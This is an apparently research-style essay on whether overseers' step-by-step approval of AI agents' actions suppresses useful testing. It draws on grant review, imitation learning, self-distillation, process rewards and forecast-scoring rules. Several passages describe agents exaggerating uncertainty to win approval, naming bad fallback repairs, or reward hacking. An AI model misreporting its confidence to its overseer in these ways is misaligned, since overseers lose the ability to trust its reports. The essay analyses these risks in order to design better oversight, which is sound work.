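A single bad review can act almost as a veto. *Choose Your Moments* cites a 2020 study by Jerrim and de Vries in which one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were very good. The researchers in *Choose Your Moments* gave low and high scores about equal weight, but a demanding cutoff can still produce a veto, because a score near the top of the scale has much more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a proposal needs an average of 7.5. Four scores of 8 and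 one of 2 average 6.8, so the low score is enough to reject it. Four scores of 7 and one of 9 average 7.4, so the proposal still falls short despite the high score.

Tight budgets may make this worse. In a second experiment, 250 researchers each chose four projects and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project that had divided its reviewers. When they could add a fifth project instead, they showed no preference for a divisive one.

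### Evidence that panels choose well

Li and Agha (2015), annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for the scientist's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents.

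Scores predicted exceptional success even better. The same difference in scores was associated with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels reward only safe, mediocre work, and it contrasts with the poor forecasts of the language-technology experts in the previous section. NIH reviewers read full proposals and discuss them, and Li and Agha had far more cases, which made a modest amount of skill easier to detect.

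But a panel can forecast well and still be biased against risky proposals. If reviewers judged quality perfectly but then took one point off every risky proposal, their scores would still predict results, yet some risky proposals would lose to slightly worse safe ones. Li and Agha consider it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, because better scores were associated with higher-impact research among the grants it funded. They could not check this directly because they had no results from rejected proposals.

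Panels do appear to miss some good work. About 1% of the funded grants had scores so poor that NIH staff must have made an exception for them, and these grants did better than their scores predicted. Staff presumably chose the most promising of the low scorers, so this result supports giving staff some discretion more than it supports ignoring the scores.

Citations and patents are also an incomplete measure of a study's value. An experiment that steers other scientists away from a dead end may attract few of either. A panel that predicts citations well could therefore still undervalue information.

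### Approving the question before the answer

Registered reports are journal articles that reviewers judge before the results exist. Researchers submit their question and method, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as they follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

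In this case, review after the work filters out more disappointing answers than review before it. Authors also have less reason to hide a null result once a journal has promised to publish it. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, because authors choose the format and may prefer it for replications or for claims they doubt. So the gap doesn't measure the effect of review alone, but it does show that a large share of studies approved in advance can report null findings.

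Whether review selects against exploratory research probably depends on what reviewers have to judge. A grant panel often judges whether a project will succeed, while reviewers of a registered report judge whether the question is worth answering and whether the method would answer it. In the repair example, an overseer who is 95% sure of cause X expects the test to confirm X, but can still agree that it would distinguish X from Y. They would still have to weigh the agent's doubt about X against the cost of the test.

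### Lotteries and wildcards

Some funders have responded to unreliable review by leaving part of the decision to chance. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, introduced one in 2017 for its *Experiment!* grants. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, describes *Experiment!* as a small grant scheme for high-risk, high-gain ideas. According to the Volkswagen Foundation, outside evaluators concluded that the method suits research meant to break new ground and can make grant holders more diverse. The evaluators interviewed grant holders and compared awards before and after the lottery was introduced, so other changes over the same years could have affected the results.

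Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, in which a jury screens anonymous proposals and a lottery decides some of the awards. Researchers called their projects "hop-or-drop" science because they did not know whether the methods would work or even whether the questions had answers. The programme funded uncertain work, but the jury and the anonymity may have contributed to this as much as the lottery did.

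The British Academy adopted a partial lottery in 2022 to save assessors' time and reduce unconscious bias. Interim results reported in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) show many more scholars from ethnic minorities applying and winning, but a change in who gets grants is weak evidence of how exploratory their research is. Mesa reports in *Q&A* that Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, hoped for more innovative projects when it began a three-year trial.

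A lottery keeps reviewers' bias against exploratory proposals out of the final selection, but it can't correct the same bias in the screening that comes before it. Suppose reviewers receive equal numbers of safe and exploratory proposals, equally good, and shortlist 60% of the safe ones and 40% of the exploratory ones. If a lottery picks the winners from the shortlist, on average 40% of them will be exploratory. If the reviewers pick the winners with the same bias, funding 60% of the shortlisted safe proposals and 40% of the exploratory ones, the exploratory share falls to about 31%.

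A wildcard, or golden ticket, lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. In the averaging example, either reviewer who gave the divisive proposal a 9 could use one to fund it. According to EUI Library's *Wildcard in the review panel*, the Volkswagen Foundation and Denmark's Villum Fonden use wildcards, and the US National Science Foundation was working towards adopting them as of October 2025. Like any rule that requires only one approval, wildcards let through more bad proposals as well as more good ones. Giving each reviewer only one or two limits how many bad proposals are funded this way.

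Separate schemes for risky work can still fail if scientists must return to an ordinary panel afterwards. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out that researchers use NIH's small R21 grants to prepare for R01 applications, which gives them a strong reason to produce something publishable quickly.

### From grants to an agent's actions

The average NIH research grant was worth more than $580,000 in 2021, and officials have to answer for failures. Many of an agent's tests cost a few cents, so an overseer has less reason to fear wasting money on them, and a minute spent deciding may cost more than the test. Caution that is reasonable for a large grant would be misplaced for such a test, unless it could do damage.

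Agents also get results faster. A grant panel may wait years to see the results of the research it funded, while an overseer can see a test's result in minutes and adjust. But overseers learn only from tests that run, so an overseer who wrongly believes that a certain kind of test is useless, and always refuses it, will never see the evidence against that belief. Approving a small random share of the harmless tests they would otherwise refuse would correct this, and overseers would get more from such a lottery than most funders can.

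A slight bias against exploratory work is more serious for agents than in grant review because it is applied repeatedly, especially in training. NIH still renewed about two in five of the riskiest grants, but a training process that consistently scores tests slightly lower than guesses could push an agent to stop testing almost entirely.

Competition for money also makes funding panels different from overseers. When a panel rejects a study, the money can fund another, so a panel's bias against exploratory research mostly changes the mix of research, while an overseer's can reduce the total amount. But an overseer with no fixed budget never has to refuse a good test because a better one exists.

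The grant studies also measure risk, novelty and disagreement, not the value of information. The test in the repair example is routine and certain to work, so evidence that panels avoid risky proposals applies more to an agent proposing an open-ended investigation than to one running a standard diagnostic.

For grants, we lack evidence about what would have happened to the rejected proposals. Azoulay (2023) asks NIH to let researchers study its records of unfunded applications, help validate measures of risk, and run randomised trials of changes to peer review. Those records would not include projects that nobody dared to propose. In a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private scheme, 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them.

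A funder could go further by awarding some grants at random among proposals its panel scored just below the cutoff. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used New Zealand's funding lottery in a similar way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, comparing winners with losers among 88 shortlisted researchers over an average of 3.8 years. To detect a bias against risky proposals, researchers would need to compare risky and safe proposals that had received the same score. If the risky ones consistently proved more valuable, counting what other scientists learned from the failures, the panel had been scoring them too low.

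## What happens when AI agents are trained on judgments of single steps?

Each low score in training makes an agent less likely to propose the same idea again, whereas a scientist whose proposal is rejected can keep the idea and apply elsewhere. The closest experiments on how this affects information-gathering involve agents that copy better-informed experts, chatbots that learn when to ask a question, and language models that receive a score for each step of their reasoning. None of them trains an agent on an overseer's approval of real tests, so each covers only part of the question.

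### Copying an expert who already knows

In imitation learning, a student policy learns to choose the action a teacher would choose in the same situation. The teacher is often a program that has information the student never gets, such as a full map of a building. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap.

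One of the environments is a line of squares with a goal that is equally likely to be at either end. Suppose the line runs from −10 to 10, and the student starts at 0 and can see only one square to either side. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks there in 10 steps. The student doesn't know, so its best plan is to pick a direction, walk 9 steps until the end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there. This takes 19 steps on average.

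A student that copies the teacher never learns this plan. The teacher goes left from the middle squares in half of the episodes and right in the other half. The student can't tell these episodes apart, so it learns to go left or right at random on every step. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and 91 to reach the goal.

Weihs and colleagues prove that a student that learns perfectly chooses each action with the teacher's average probability over all situations that look the same to the student. More data cannot fix this. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) likewise proves that copying a fully informed expert can give a worse policy than necessary, even with unlimited data.

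In the repair example, a teacher who knows the cause of each fault applies repair A to half of the faults and repair B to the rest, and never tests. The student learns to choose between the repairs at random with even odds, which is worth 50, when testing would be worth 90. If X is 80% likely given the logs, the student applies repair A 80% of the time and repair B 20%. That is worth 68, less than the 80 it would get by always applying repair A.

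The teacher here is right about every fault, unlike the overseer who was wrongly 95% sure of X. The harm comes from teaching the student to do what the teacher would do. If the same teacher scored actions by their outcomes, as Christiano suggested, the student would learn to test.

Weihs and colleagues measured the harm in a game with several doors. One door opens only with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the door that gives 2 changes every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The student doesn't know, so imitating the teacher leads it to open one of the doors without a code at random. Its average reward was −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it never found the code, and mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning scored at best −0.17.

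They also varied how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of the line environment. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. Performance dropped sharply when the teacher saw even slightly further, although the biggest differences in vision did not always reduce it the most.

### Teachers that allow for what the student can't see

The remedy, called ADVISOR, has the student copy the teacher only where copying is possible. An auxiliary policy tries to predict the teacher's action from what the student sees. If the teacher always picks one action and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability *p*, imitation gets a weight of *p*^α, where the designer chooses α. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets the rest. If α is 5 and *p* is 0.5, the weight on imitation is about 3%.

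ADVISOR got the maximum score of 1 in the door game. When navigating to a given point in a realistic simulation, it succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. It did slightly worse than reinforcement learning at finding named objects, with 29.9% against 31.6%.

But ADVISOR relies on an outcome reward wherever the teacher knows more than the student, which is where the student has the most reason to test. Giving up stepwise supervision at those points fixes the imitation gap but brings back the risk of reward hacking. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman et al., 2023) proposes Elf Distillation, a method that also uses rewards from the environment when following the expert isn't enough. It outperformed a range of other methods in small grid worlds and in Vizdoom, a 3D game.

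Designers can change the teacher instead. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) describes a way to train language-model agents in which the informed teacher stays close to what an expert without the extra information would do. In the repair example, an expert who hadn't seen the cause would run the test, so such a teacher would have to recommend testing too.

A student can also recover by itself if its own experience reveals what the teacher knew. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) used a game with five levers, one of which is correct throughout an episode. The teacher knows which lever is correct and usually pulls it. The student doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal, sometimes false, about whether it chose correctly.

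Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each wrong one 2.5% of the time, and the signal is right 80% of the time. The student pulls a lever at random, and the signal marks it as wrong. The chance that this lever is correct should fall from 20% to about 6%. But a student that has learned only from recordings of the expert treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. Since the expert is 36 times as likely to pull a lever when it is correct, this student puts the chance that its lever is correct at 69%.

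Swamy and colleagues found that students trained on recordings of the expert could keep pulling their first lever for 2,000 steps and succeed only a fifth of the time, no better than chance. Students that practised while the expert corrected them matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. In a simulated running task, students trained on recordings did worse when given a memory of recent steps.

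This is encouraging for approval rewards, which also judge the agent's own actions. But the guarantee requires that the student can recover from early mistakes, and the repair agent gets only one repair. The student in the lever game also receives information whatever it does, while the repair agent learns the cause before the repair only if it chooses to test.

### Language models that stop saying "wait"

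Since early 2026, researchers have used a similar method, on-policy self-distillation, on language models. A model attempts a problem, and a copy of it that has also seen the solution scores every token, or word fragment, of the attempt. Training moves the original's probabilities towards the copy's. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) count more than two hundred works on the method and point out that researchers studying it have largely overlooked the earlier results from robotics.

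Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" before rereading an argument. Rereading resembles a test, since it takes time, doesn't advance the solution, and helps only if the argument might be wrong. A teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to reread the argument.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model with different teachers and tested it on three mathematics competitions.

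| Training | Average accuracy | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Larger teacher, without the solution | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| The same larger teacher, shown the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |

Both teachers judged every token, so judging in small steps did not cause the decline by itself. The teachers differed in what they knew. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", and the informed teacher gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student had given it.

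All five reasoning models that Kaur and colleagues trained this way on mathematics got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points, when the informed teacher was a copy of the student. The loss appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. Kaur and colleagues say their results do not establish that the models scored lower because they reconsidered less.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a cause. On 100 problems, a model used about 183 words expressing doubt per answer when it worked alone and about 9 when it was given a full solution. They then trained separate copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition, fell from 55% to 51% after training on answers written without the solution, and to 20% after training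 on answers written with it.

The next experiment used ordinary outcome-based training but gave words of doubt a negative score even when the final answer was right. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. A model might keep a habit of checking that overseers never reward, as suggested earlier, but penalising signs of doubt lowered accuracy in this experiment.

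Doubt was also sometimes unnecessary. In chemistry, where the 2,400 questions covered only six types of problem, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty matters more as tasks become more varied. Likewise, in the repair example, an agent that sees the same fault every day can stop testing for it.

Other results are mixed. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares two settings where a teacher with the full solution helped and one where it did harm. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) attributes most reported gains to overfitting or to reasoning habits the model already had, so a higher score is poor evidence that a student has learned the information its teacher had.

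What the teacher knows may explain part of the variation. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which the method worked when the teacher's extra information was a rule that applied to every problem, and failed when it was the answer to one problem. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites another study, which attributes failures in mathematics to the student learning an average of its teachers, a result Weihs and colleagues proved for imitation. A student can learn the rule "test when the logs conflict" and apply it to new faults, whereas the answer "the cause is Y" applies to only one fault.

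It is less clear how much of the solution a teacher can safely see. Robert and Qader rank the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show, though they acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking. Kaur and colleagues found that showing it did less harm than showing a full solution. This matters in practice because Cursor trains its Composer 2.5 coding agent with short hints that only the teacher sees.

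### Raters who see one turn

People who rate chatbots usually compare possible next replies without seeing the conversation that would follow each one. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) hypothesizes that this leads raters to prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question.

Suppose ten people ask a chatbot about "football", and six mean the American game and four mean soccer. An answer about the American game satisfies six of them. Asking which game they mean satisfies nobody immediately, but if the chatbot can then answer correctly 90% of the time, it satisfies nine. Asking is better whenever that accuracy is above 60%.

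Zhang and colleagues built this comparison into their training labels. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, the model replied, and the label depended on how many users got the answer they wanted. A direct answer won any tie, which discouraged needless questions.

The evaluation used 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it gives. For all three base models, training on the two-turn labels gave scores 4 to 5% higher than training on standard labels, even though an answer given after a clarifying question had to be right for the particular user. A version trained to decide when to ask a clarifying question was also 3% more accurate in that decision than existing methods.

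The result shows that how far ahead a judge looks can affect whether a model learns to ask questions. It doesn't show that human raters dislike questions, because the users were simulated. In the evaluation, GPT-4 played each user, was given the answer the user wanted, and replied to every question that had a relevant answer. Real users may lose patience with questions, but the extra turn affected the labels only when there was a tie to break.

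The later methods of Kong and colleagues and of Auzina and colleagues, described above, reward useful questions by scoring each one separately for what it changes. Both did better than outcome-based training. So the number of steps a judge considers matters less if the score for a single step measures what the agent learns, though these experiments also used known answers or simulated users.

### Scoring a step by the progress it makes

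Language models that solve mathematics problems often learn from a process reward model, a program that scores each step of a solution. Earlier versions mostly scored steps on whether they were correct or relevant. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that this can penalise useful steps, since a model may have to write something trivial, repetitive or even wrong before reaching the answer.

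They score a step by how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. A separate model, called the prover, tries to finish the problem from before the step and from after it. The score is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V*(*s*) is the prover's success rate from the partial solution *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its success rate once step *a* has been added. Training adds a multiple of this score to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Because running the prover at every step would be slow, Setlur and colleagues train a "process advantage verifier" to predict the score.

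The best prover is moderately strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the original model *K* attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the stronger prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For example, *p* might be 10% after a good step and 2% after a poor one.

| Attempts allowed | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
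|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 55 points |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Almost 0 |

With 500 attempts, the prover succeeds after any step, so its success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from poor ones. A prover weaker than the model in training can be more useful, as long as it succeeds more often after good steps than after poor ones.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, adding the progress score raised accuracy by more than 6% and required only a sixth to a fifth as many training samples. Using the score to guide a search for solutions raised accuracy by more than 8% compared with ranking finished solutions, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. Earlier process rewards that needed no human labels had improved results by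 only 1 to 2%.

In the repair example, the progress score measures how much the test's information is worth to the prover. The test scores 50 points if the prover has even odds of success without it. If the prover already knows the cause, it succeeds with or without the test, so the test scores 0, however much the agent needs it. An overseer who knows the answer is in the same position as this second prover.

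A prover that is wrongly 95% sure that X caused the fault would expect the test to raise its success rate by only 5 points. But Setlur and colleagues measure success by letting the prover try. If half of the faults come from Y, this prover succeeds half the time without the test and every time with it, provided it accepts the result, so the measured gain is 50 points. Measuring progress this way therefore corrects for a prover's false confidence, but the test would still score nothing with a prover that already knew the cause.

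A score of 0 does little harm in Setlur and colleagues' method, because the reward for the final answer can still teach the agent to test. An agent trained on progress scores alone would learn only from the cost of 10. Their study also covered only mathematics, where every step is the model's own reasoning and none brings in outside facts, so applying its results to tests is an extrapolation.

### Other reasons for poor exploration

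Agents may explore poorly even when nobody judges their individual steps. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents and college students played 20 text games with hidden, often strange rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players had several attempts at each game, and their moves didn't need approval.

Agents repeated themselves more than the best human players did. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the similarity between one attempt's actions and the next's averaged 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the three best human players of each game. After a worse attempt, those humans set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. In one run of a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Claude Opus 5 failed a few times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible,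 and kept making the ones it could already make.

The comparison favours the humans, because Li and colleagues picked the best of 21 to 30 players for each game. Top scores in the best human records averaged 84.3 out of 100, only slightly above the best agent's 81.8. Agents can also have a higher average score across attempts than humans, so repeating what works is not always a mistake.

Some of the weakness comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. GPT-5.6-SOL's average top score was 57.0 in one harness and 74.3 in another. Memory can also limit exploration. After a single combination of ingredients failed, one system wrote itself an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

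Ordinary reinforcement learning may also gradually reduce the variety of a model's answers, even when its reward depends only on outcomes. Robert and Qader describe how each update that favours one correct answer makes other correct answers less likely. They cite a study in which self-distillation raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

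A model might pick up the habit even before reinforcement learning begins. Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it written by people who already knew what they wanted to say. Like the student in the lever game, a model trained this way could mistake its own earlier guess for the choice of someone who knew better. This would explain why agents repeat themselves, but the games can't confirm it, because Li and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary their training.

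### An experiment to separate the causes

Kaur and colleagues' comparison is a good starting point because they kept the student and teacher fixed and changed only whether the teacher saw the solution. A similar experiment could use planted software faults, as in the overseer study proposed earlier, and an agent that can run real tests. Researchers would train copies of one model in three ways: on outcomes, on step scores from a judge who sees only what the agent sees, and on step scores from a judge who also knows the cause of the fault.

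| Main cause of too little testing | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The judge knows more than the agent | Testing falls only under the informed judge |
| Scoring steps one at a time | Testing falls under both judges but not under outcome rewards |
| Reinforcement learning in general | Testing falls in all three groups |
| Earlier training or the harness | The model tests too little before this training starts |

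Running the original model in two harnesses would distinguish the last two possibilities. A fourth group could have a judge who is wrongly 95% sure of X, as in the repair example. Judges in every group should get the same instructions, because asking them to predict the agent's next step could change their scores.

The researchers would need some faults where the agent is 50% sure after reading the logs and others where it is 95% sure. Testing gains 40 on the first kind and loses 5 on the second, so a fall in testing is a problem only if it affects the first. They would also have to repeat the training several times in each group, since a thousand runs of one trained model show only how that model behaves. Finally, they could tell each trained agent to test before every repair. If an agent then chose good tests and used the results well, it would have lost only the habit of testing, and a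 change of instructions might be enough to restore that habit.

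## Can an agent show its uncertainty to an overseer?

An overseer who knew how unsure the agent was could value many tests correctly without waiting for their results. The agent can describe its doubt when it asks for approval, but it may misjudge that doubt or exaggerate it to get permission.

### What a request should contain

A useful request contains everything the overseer needs to calculate the value of the information. For the test in the repair example, it might look like this:

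| Part of the request | In the repair example | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Apply repair A now, apply repair B now, or test first | Whether a cheaper option is missing, such as asking the overseer |
| Probability of each result | 50% that the test points to X, 50% that it points to Y | Little in advance, apart from the evidence the agent cites |
| Choice after each result | Repair A after X, repair B after Y | Whether the choices differ, and later whether the agent keeps to them |
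| Choice without the test | Repair A | What the agent does after a refusal |
| Cost | 10 | Prices and records of earlier tests |

The overseer usually knows what a successful repair is worth, so they can work out that testing is worth 90 to this agent and guessing is worth 50.

An overseer who knows nothing about the odds can still spot some useless tests by looking at the agent's planned choices. If the agent would apply repair A after either result, the test can't help. The overseer can also catch a test whose answer is already in the logs, but only by finding it there.

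The probabilities are the hardest part to check, so the agent should include its evidence, which here is an error message it considers 19 times as likely under Y as under X. The overseer can confirm that the message is in the logs, and doesn't have to accept the figure of 19. The test is worth running if confidence in X is below 90%, and an overseer who starts at 95% will drop below 90% even if the message is only a little more than twice as likely under Y. But the agent could leave out evidence that points to X, or have doubts that it can't put into words.

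### Scoring the agent's probabilities

One test result can't show that a report of 50% was wrong. A scoring rule can still make honesty the agent's best policy. Under the Brier score from Gross and Bergstrom's example, which penalises the squared error of a forecast, an agent that believes cause X has probability *q* but reports *r* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

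The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise. This makes the Brier score strictly proper. If the penalty were simply the distance between the report and the truth, an agent that was 60% sure of X would minimise its expected penalty by reporting 100%.

An agent that is 95% sure of X and reports 50% expects a Brier penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for an honest report. The agent therefore does better by reporting honestly, unless it values approval at more than the difference of 0.2025.

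However, a smaller exaggeration than claiming even odds may be enough. If the overseer approves any test where the less likely cause has a 10% chance, an agent that is 95% sure can report 90%, which adds only 0.0025 to its expected penalty. To deter this, designers can make the penalties larger. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the agent and every penalty is multiplied by 1,000. Exaggerating would then add 2.5 to this agent's expected penalty, which is more than approval is worth, so it would report honestly. Agents that are between 90% and about 93% sure would still exaggerate, but the overseer would lose at most about 3 from each needless test.

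As another remedy, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) suggests compensating experts for what they lose when a decision goes against them. An agent that received 1 after every refusal would gain nothing by exaggerating to win approval. But designers would have to know what approval is worth to the agent, and the agent could collect the compensation by requesting tests it doesn't want.

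Scoring can also discourage the most useful requests. An honest agent expects a penalty of 0.25 when it is at even odds, about five times the penalty it expects when it is 95% sure. If the overseer scores only requests for tests, agents can avoid penalties by not asking when they are most uncertain. The overseer can prevent this by requiring a forecast for every fault, whether or not the agent wants to test.

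### When a refused test leaves nothing to score

If the overseer refuses a test, nobody learns what the result would have been. In the repair example, the repair may reveal the cause anyway, since repair A fails if the cause is Y. But in many investigations, only the test would reveal the answer.

Researchers have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts estimate the probability of each outcome under each option and a decision-maker uses their forecasts to choose an option. Othman and Sandholm noticed in 2010 that scoring experts only on their forecasts for the chosen option can reward lying.

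*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The market's current forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but gives solar only a one-third chance. Experts earn money by improving on the previous forecast for the option the company chooses.

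If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it has not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers worse, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty every expert's best policy, whatever the final forecast, only if each option always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the company will never choose. Any given report has the same expected score for both, so no scoring system can lead each of them to report their own belief. There are rare exceptions when the market has only one expert.

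If every option has some chance of being chosen, the decision-maker can get honest reports by dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. The score for an option with a 5% chance is multiplied by 20 when that option is chosen, so on average it counts as much as if the option were certain to be chosen. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

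The chance of choosing an option the decision-maker thinks is worse can be very small, but they must sometimes carry out such an option, and experts may not believe they will. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact rule for choosing as long as they trust that every option could be chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a case that needs no deliberate randomness. Several people report at once without seeing each other's reports, so none can be sure what the decision will be.

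An overseer using this method would have to run a few of the tests they would rather refuse. They could do this with harmless tests but not with dangerous ones, so the method can't ensure honest forecasts about the tests that most need scrutiny. The proof also assumes that experts don't care which option the decision-maker chooses. An agent that wants to run a test does care, so the penalties still have to outweigh what approval is worth to it.

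Chen and colleagues also describe an alternative without randomness, in which the decision-maker asks one expert to recommend an option and pays that expert a share of the profit. An agent given a similar share in the repaired system would recommend testing only when it was unsure enough to make the test worthwhile. But this rewards the agent for outcomes, so it carries the usual risk of reward hacking.

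### Approving refused tests at random

Random approval can also measure how much useful testing an overseer prevents. Suppose an overseer refuses 200 harmless requests to run tests, and software picks 5% of them at random to run anyway. If those 10 tests gain an average of 12 each after costs, refusing all 200 would forgo about 2,400. A negative average would mean the refusals prevented losses.

The request should say what the agent would do without the test, because the overseer needs this to calculate each gain. If the agent would have applied repair A, a test that finds Y gains 90 and a test that finds X loses 10. An agent could make its tests look valuable by naming a bad repair. The software can discourage this by making the agent carry out the repair it named whenever a refusal stands, which happens for 19 out of 20 refusals.

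Ten tests are too few for a reliable estimate. If gains vary as much as they do in the repair example, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 18 to a gain of 42. Refusing all 200 requests could therefore have done anything from saving about 3,500 to losing about 8,300. Reliably distinguishing an average gain of 12 from zero would take about 93 tests. An overseer who tests 5% of the requests they refuse would need nearly 1,900 refusals to reach that number. If the tests are cheap, the overseer could test half of the refused requests and need fewer than 200 refusals.

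A sample of ten tests can show that an overseer is badly overconfident, long before there are enough tests to measure how much harm its refusals do. Suppose all ten concern faults where the overseer was 95% sure of X and the agent thought X and Y equally likely. The chance that three or more tests find Y is only about 1% if the overseer's estimate is right, but about 95% if the agent's is.

Random approval misses some kinds of suppression. If an agent has learned not to propose tests, there are no refusals to sample. To detect this, software could run a test before a random share of the repairs for which the agent didn't request one, and check whether the results would have changed the repair. When an inquiry has several steps, a single random draw should decide whether to approve all of them. If each of five steps had a separate 5% chance of approval, the agent would almost never reach the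 result.

### How well models know what they don't know

An honest report is useful only if the agent has a reasonable idea of how likely it is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

Agents also overestimate their chances of success on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate copies of each model then reviewed the finished work without running it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

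| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three, but *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found the same tendency on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41.

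An overseer can correct for consistent overconfidence by keeping records. If an agent has been right 60% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, the overseer can treat its next report of 90% as 60%. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, a simple statistical correction like this almost eliminated the average error in GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates.

But the correction doesn't show the overseer which tasks will fail. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher probability of success to a task it completed than to one it failed. Guessing would score 50%. Estimates made before the work started scored 53% to 64%, and reviews of the finished work scored 51% to 58%. An agent that succeeded on 35% of tasks and reported 35% for every task would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would give the overseer no reason to approve one test over another.

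Doubt that arose during the work was no more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail. This is discouraging, because agents often ask for tests partway through a task. However, the study didn't ask about doubt over a single fact, such as whether X or Y caused a fault, which is different from doubt about a whole task.

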